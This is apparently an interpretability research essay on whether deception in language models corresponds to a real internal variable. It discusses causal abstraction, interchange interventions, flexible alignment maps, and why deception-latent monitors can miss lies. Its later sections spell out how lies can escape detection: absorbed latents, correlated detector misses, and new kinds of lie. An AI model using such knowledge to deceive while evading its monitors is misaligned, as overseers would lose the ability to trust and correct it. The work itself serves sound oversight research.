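Deception could be a real pattern in a model's behaviour, whether or not any latent corresponds to it, if a rule describes the false answers in fewer bits than recording each answer separately. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of them falsely. Recording which answers are false takes 1,000 bits. If the rule "false whenever the truth would lose a sale" is right in 950 cases, recording the 50 exceptions takes about 286 bits. The rule saves roughly 700 bits, minus the bits needed to state it, and should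 also help predict new answers.

Of the three positions, this one gives the most substantial sense in which deception could exist at a coarse granularity and not at a fine one. It also allows several patterns in the same data, since a simple rule with many exceptions and a complicated rule with few can both save space. One kind of deception and 16 kinds could therefore both be real. But the position has a problem, because a rule's length depends on the language used to state it. "Would lose a sale" is short in English, but a program that works it out from a model's activations might have to be very long.

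### A formal test for coarse variables

Good prediction does not guarantee that a coarse description stays correct when someone changes the system. *Causal abstraction* is a formal test of this, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed for neural networks. It compares a fine model L, such as a network with all its activations, with a coarse model H that has only a few variables. A function τ converts states of L into states of H, and another function, ω, converts interventions on L into interventions on H. The coarse model passes if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

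τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then making the matching intervention on the summary.

In the basic version, each coarse variable summarises a group of fine variables, and the groups do not overlap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning? (2026)* uses the word "fiber" for the set of fine values that map to the same coarse value. If a model consists only of inputs, one group of fine variables and an output, the coarse variable is a faithful summary when, for any given input, all fine values in the same fiber lead to the same output.

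The laptop example can be described with two fine variables. The first equals 1 if the model denies the battery fault, and the second equals 1 if the model leaves the fault out of its main answer. The coarse variable, "deception", equals 1 if either fine variable does.

| Denial | Omission | Deception | Does the reply hide the fault? | Does it contain a false statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
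| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The last three rows form one fiber. All three replies hide the fault, so "deception" is enough to predict whether the customer learns about the battery. But the second and third rows differ in whether the reply contains a false statement, so "deception" alone can't predict that. A researcher who wants to explain false statements has to keep denial separate.

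The right granularity here depends on the effect one wants to explain, not on dictionary size. Geiger and colleagues illustrate a similar point with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet. Likewise, saying that denial caused the customer's ignorance suggests that a model unable to deny the fault would have disclosed it, when it might have praised the screen instead.

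Real networks rarely match a coarse model exactly, so researchers measure how often the coarse model's predictions hold. In an *interchange intervention*, they run the network on one prompt, replace the values of some variables with their values from another prompt, and check the output. Suppose they copy the values of the two variables from the 60 denials and 40 omissions into honest replies. A coarse model in which deception always hides the fault would be right all 100 times, while one in which deception always produces a false statement would be right 60 times.

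Passing the test does not make a description useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks (2026)* points out that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, which explains nothing. A coarse model can also pass the test because influences cancel out. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions (2026)* describes a coarse model with two unconnected variables that is consistent under every intervention on them but does not faithfully represent the fine model. For example, sales pressure might make lying more likely through one path and less likely by the same amount through another. A coarse model could then show no link between pressure and lying, even though blocking either path would reveal a link.

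### Maps flexible enough to pass any network

In the laptop example, denial and omission already had their own variables. In a real network, researchers first have to find such variables with an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts activations into new coordinates. They usually use a rotation, assuming that concepts lie along directions.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, when the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps.

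Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation and assign whatever value the coarse model requires. After an intervention changes that value, the map can convert it back into an activation that produces the required output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

This also happened in practice. The researchers used sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other, so the correct next word is the recipient's name. The coarse variable recorded the order of the names. They reached near-perfect interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights when they used a neural network as the map. They also found alignments in small trained models that could not do the task. Someone using the same method might appear to find a deception variable in a model that cannot write a sentence.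 Probes have a similar problem, since Cover's theorem shows that a linear probe with enough dimensions can fit any labels.

Linear maps followed the model's actual ability more closely. But a linear map will miss any concepts that are not linear, and the test becomes meaningless if any map is allowed. This is the dilemma of the title, and the researchers know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

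Restricting maps to linear ones does not fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output. Its example is a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

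A made-up example shows how the gender neuron can appear to control the verb even though it is connected to nothing. The gender coordinate is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The number coordinate is −0.5 for both sentences, and the model writes "is" when this coordinate is negative and "are" when it is positive. The sentences therefore lie at (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). A researcher chooses the line at 45 degrees between the two axes and copies the position along it from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence. This adds 1 to both coordinates of the "man" sentence and moves it to (0, 0.5). The model now writes "are", so gender seems to control the verb.

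The same thing happened in real models. In Pythia 1B, a slightly extended rotation found a variable that linked the subject's gender to a plural verb, although English has no such rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, which other researchers had considered plausible. Removing the carry variable's two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly relied on them. This is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

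The result is relevant to steering experiments too. Even if adding a direction makes a model lie, the model may not use that direction when it lies unprompted. A better test of whether it does is to remove the direction and check whether ordinary lies stop.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) respond to the 2025 result by accepting that a network can easily implement an algorithm in this minimal sense. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do in new cases. The flexible maps failed to do this, because their accuracy was low on sentences with names they had not been trained on. Geiger, Harding and Icard also hold that a part of a network represents something only if the part carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part could be wrong. A harm variable would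 meet the last condition if it could switch on for a question about killing a Python process and make the model refuse.

*Really Real Patterns (2022)* addresses the problem with Dennett's test by proposing that a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation. The more complex the mapping from system to pattern, the less well the system instantiates the pattern. By this standard, a model would only weakly instantiate a deception variable that only a huge neural network could extract, even if the variable predicted every lie.

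### A hundred mechanisms, or one mechanism under a hundred latents

Two imaginary models show which measurements can settle this question. The *patchwork model* tells 100 kinds of lie, each with its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and its own effect on the reply. The *single-mechanism model* also tells 100 kinds of lie, but all of them depend on one direction, d. When it tells a lie of kind k, its activation is d + iₖ, where iₖ specifies only what the lie is about. The iₖ are perpendicular to d and to each other.

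A fine dictionary could make the two models look the same. In the patchwork model, it has one latent for each mechanism. In the single-mechanism model, absorption produces one latent for each sum d + iₖ and none for d. If the 100 kinds of lie are equally common, a researcher sees 100 narrow latents in both cases, each firing on 1% of the lies.

| Measurement | Patchwork model | Single-mechanism model |
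|---|---|---|
| Recall of the best single latent | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Alarm that combines all 100 latents | Catches every lie | Catches every lie |
| Probe trained and tested on all 100 kinds | Can be nearly perfect | Can be nearly perfect |
| Setting one latent to zero | Stops one kind of lie | Stops one kind of lie |
| Probe trained on 99 kinds, tested on the other | AUC of about 0.5 | AUC close to 1 |
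| Removing one latent's direction from all activations | Leaves the other kinds unchanged | Halves the d component of the other kinds |
| Removing the average direction of 99 kinds | Leaves the other kind unchanged | Removes 99% of d from the other kind |

The first four measurements, which include some of the most common in use, cannot distinguish the models. The pooled probe is especially misleading because it can succeed in the patchwork model by adding up 100 unrelated directions. An interchange test with an unrestricted map would not distinguish them either, because both models could pass it.

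The last three measurements work because they use one kind of lie to predict another. Setting a latent to zero has a different effect from removing its direction. A latent for lying about identity is already inactive when the model lies about money, so setting it to zero changes nothing. But its direction contains part of d, so removing that direction from every activation also weakens lies about money.

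Comparing the directions for different kinds of lie is a less reliable way to tell the two models apart. The directions have a cosine of 0 in the patchwork model and 0.5 in the single-mechanism model, but as with refusal, a shared pool of honest replies can produce a cosine of 0.5 on its own. A smaller dictionary with only one latent for all the lies could also help, because that latent could capture half of the lies' squared length in the single-mechanism model but only 1% in the patchwork model.

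Real models may fall somewhere in between, with some mechanisms common to many lies and others specific to a few. The answer may also vary by layer. Steering with distinct refusal directions can have similar effects, and 100 separate directions in an early layer could likewise feed a single mechanism in a later one. Researchers would need to repeat the tests at several layers before calling a model a patchwork.

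If features are fixed, the patchwork model has 100 features and none of them is deception. If latents are instruments, an alarm that combines all 100 works equally well in both models until a new kind of lie appears. On Dennett's view, deception could still be a real pattern in the patchwork model's behaviour, if all 100 kinds of lie tend to occur when the truth would lose a sale. Deception would then exist in the model's behaviour but have no general counterpart in its activations. Comparing the model's statements with the facts could reveal the pattern, but monitoring for a single deception direction could not.

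### When no deception latent fires

A silent deception latent is evidence of honesty only to the extent that the latent would have fired on a lie. Suppose 1% of a model's replies are deceptive. The small-dictionary latent from the laptop example fires on 92% of deceptive replies and 4% of honest ones. If it stays silent, the probability that the reply is deceptive falls from 1% to

(0.01 × 0.08) / (0.01 × 0.08 + 0.99 × 0.96) ≈ 0.08%

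When the absorbed latent, which has a recall of 0.1, does not fire, the probability falls only to about 0.9%, even if the latent never fires on honest replies. A developer therefore has to measure a latent's recall to know how much the probability falls when it does not fire.

Monitoring more replies does not necessarily help. If a narrower latent has absorbed lies about identity, the general latent does not activate on any of them. A model could claim to be human in 1,000 conversations, and a monitor that relies on the general latent would miss every claim for the same reason.

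Combining monitors has a similar limit. Two detectors that each miss 10% of lies would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if both missed the same lies. A deception latent and a probe trained on the same instructed lies may well miss the same kinds of lies.

The most direct check is to give the monitor known lies of the kind in question and see whether it fires. Even if a latent fires on all 60 of 60 test lies, its true miss rate could be as high as about 5%, by the usual 95% confidence limit, which would mean missing about 500 of 10,000 such lies. The test lies must also resemble the real ones, and lies told on instruction may not.

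This check isn't possible for a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of. The absence of an alert is then evidence of honesty only if the new kind of lie would use a mechanism that the monitor already reads, as it would in the single-mechanism model. A developer can look for evidence of this by leaving out one known kind of lie at a time and testing whether a detector built from the rest still catches it. If the detector often misses the omitted kind, the developer has little reason to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the model isn't deceiving in a new way.
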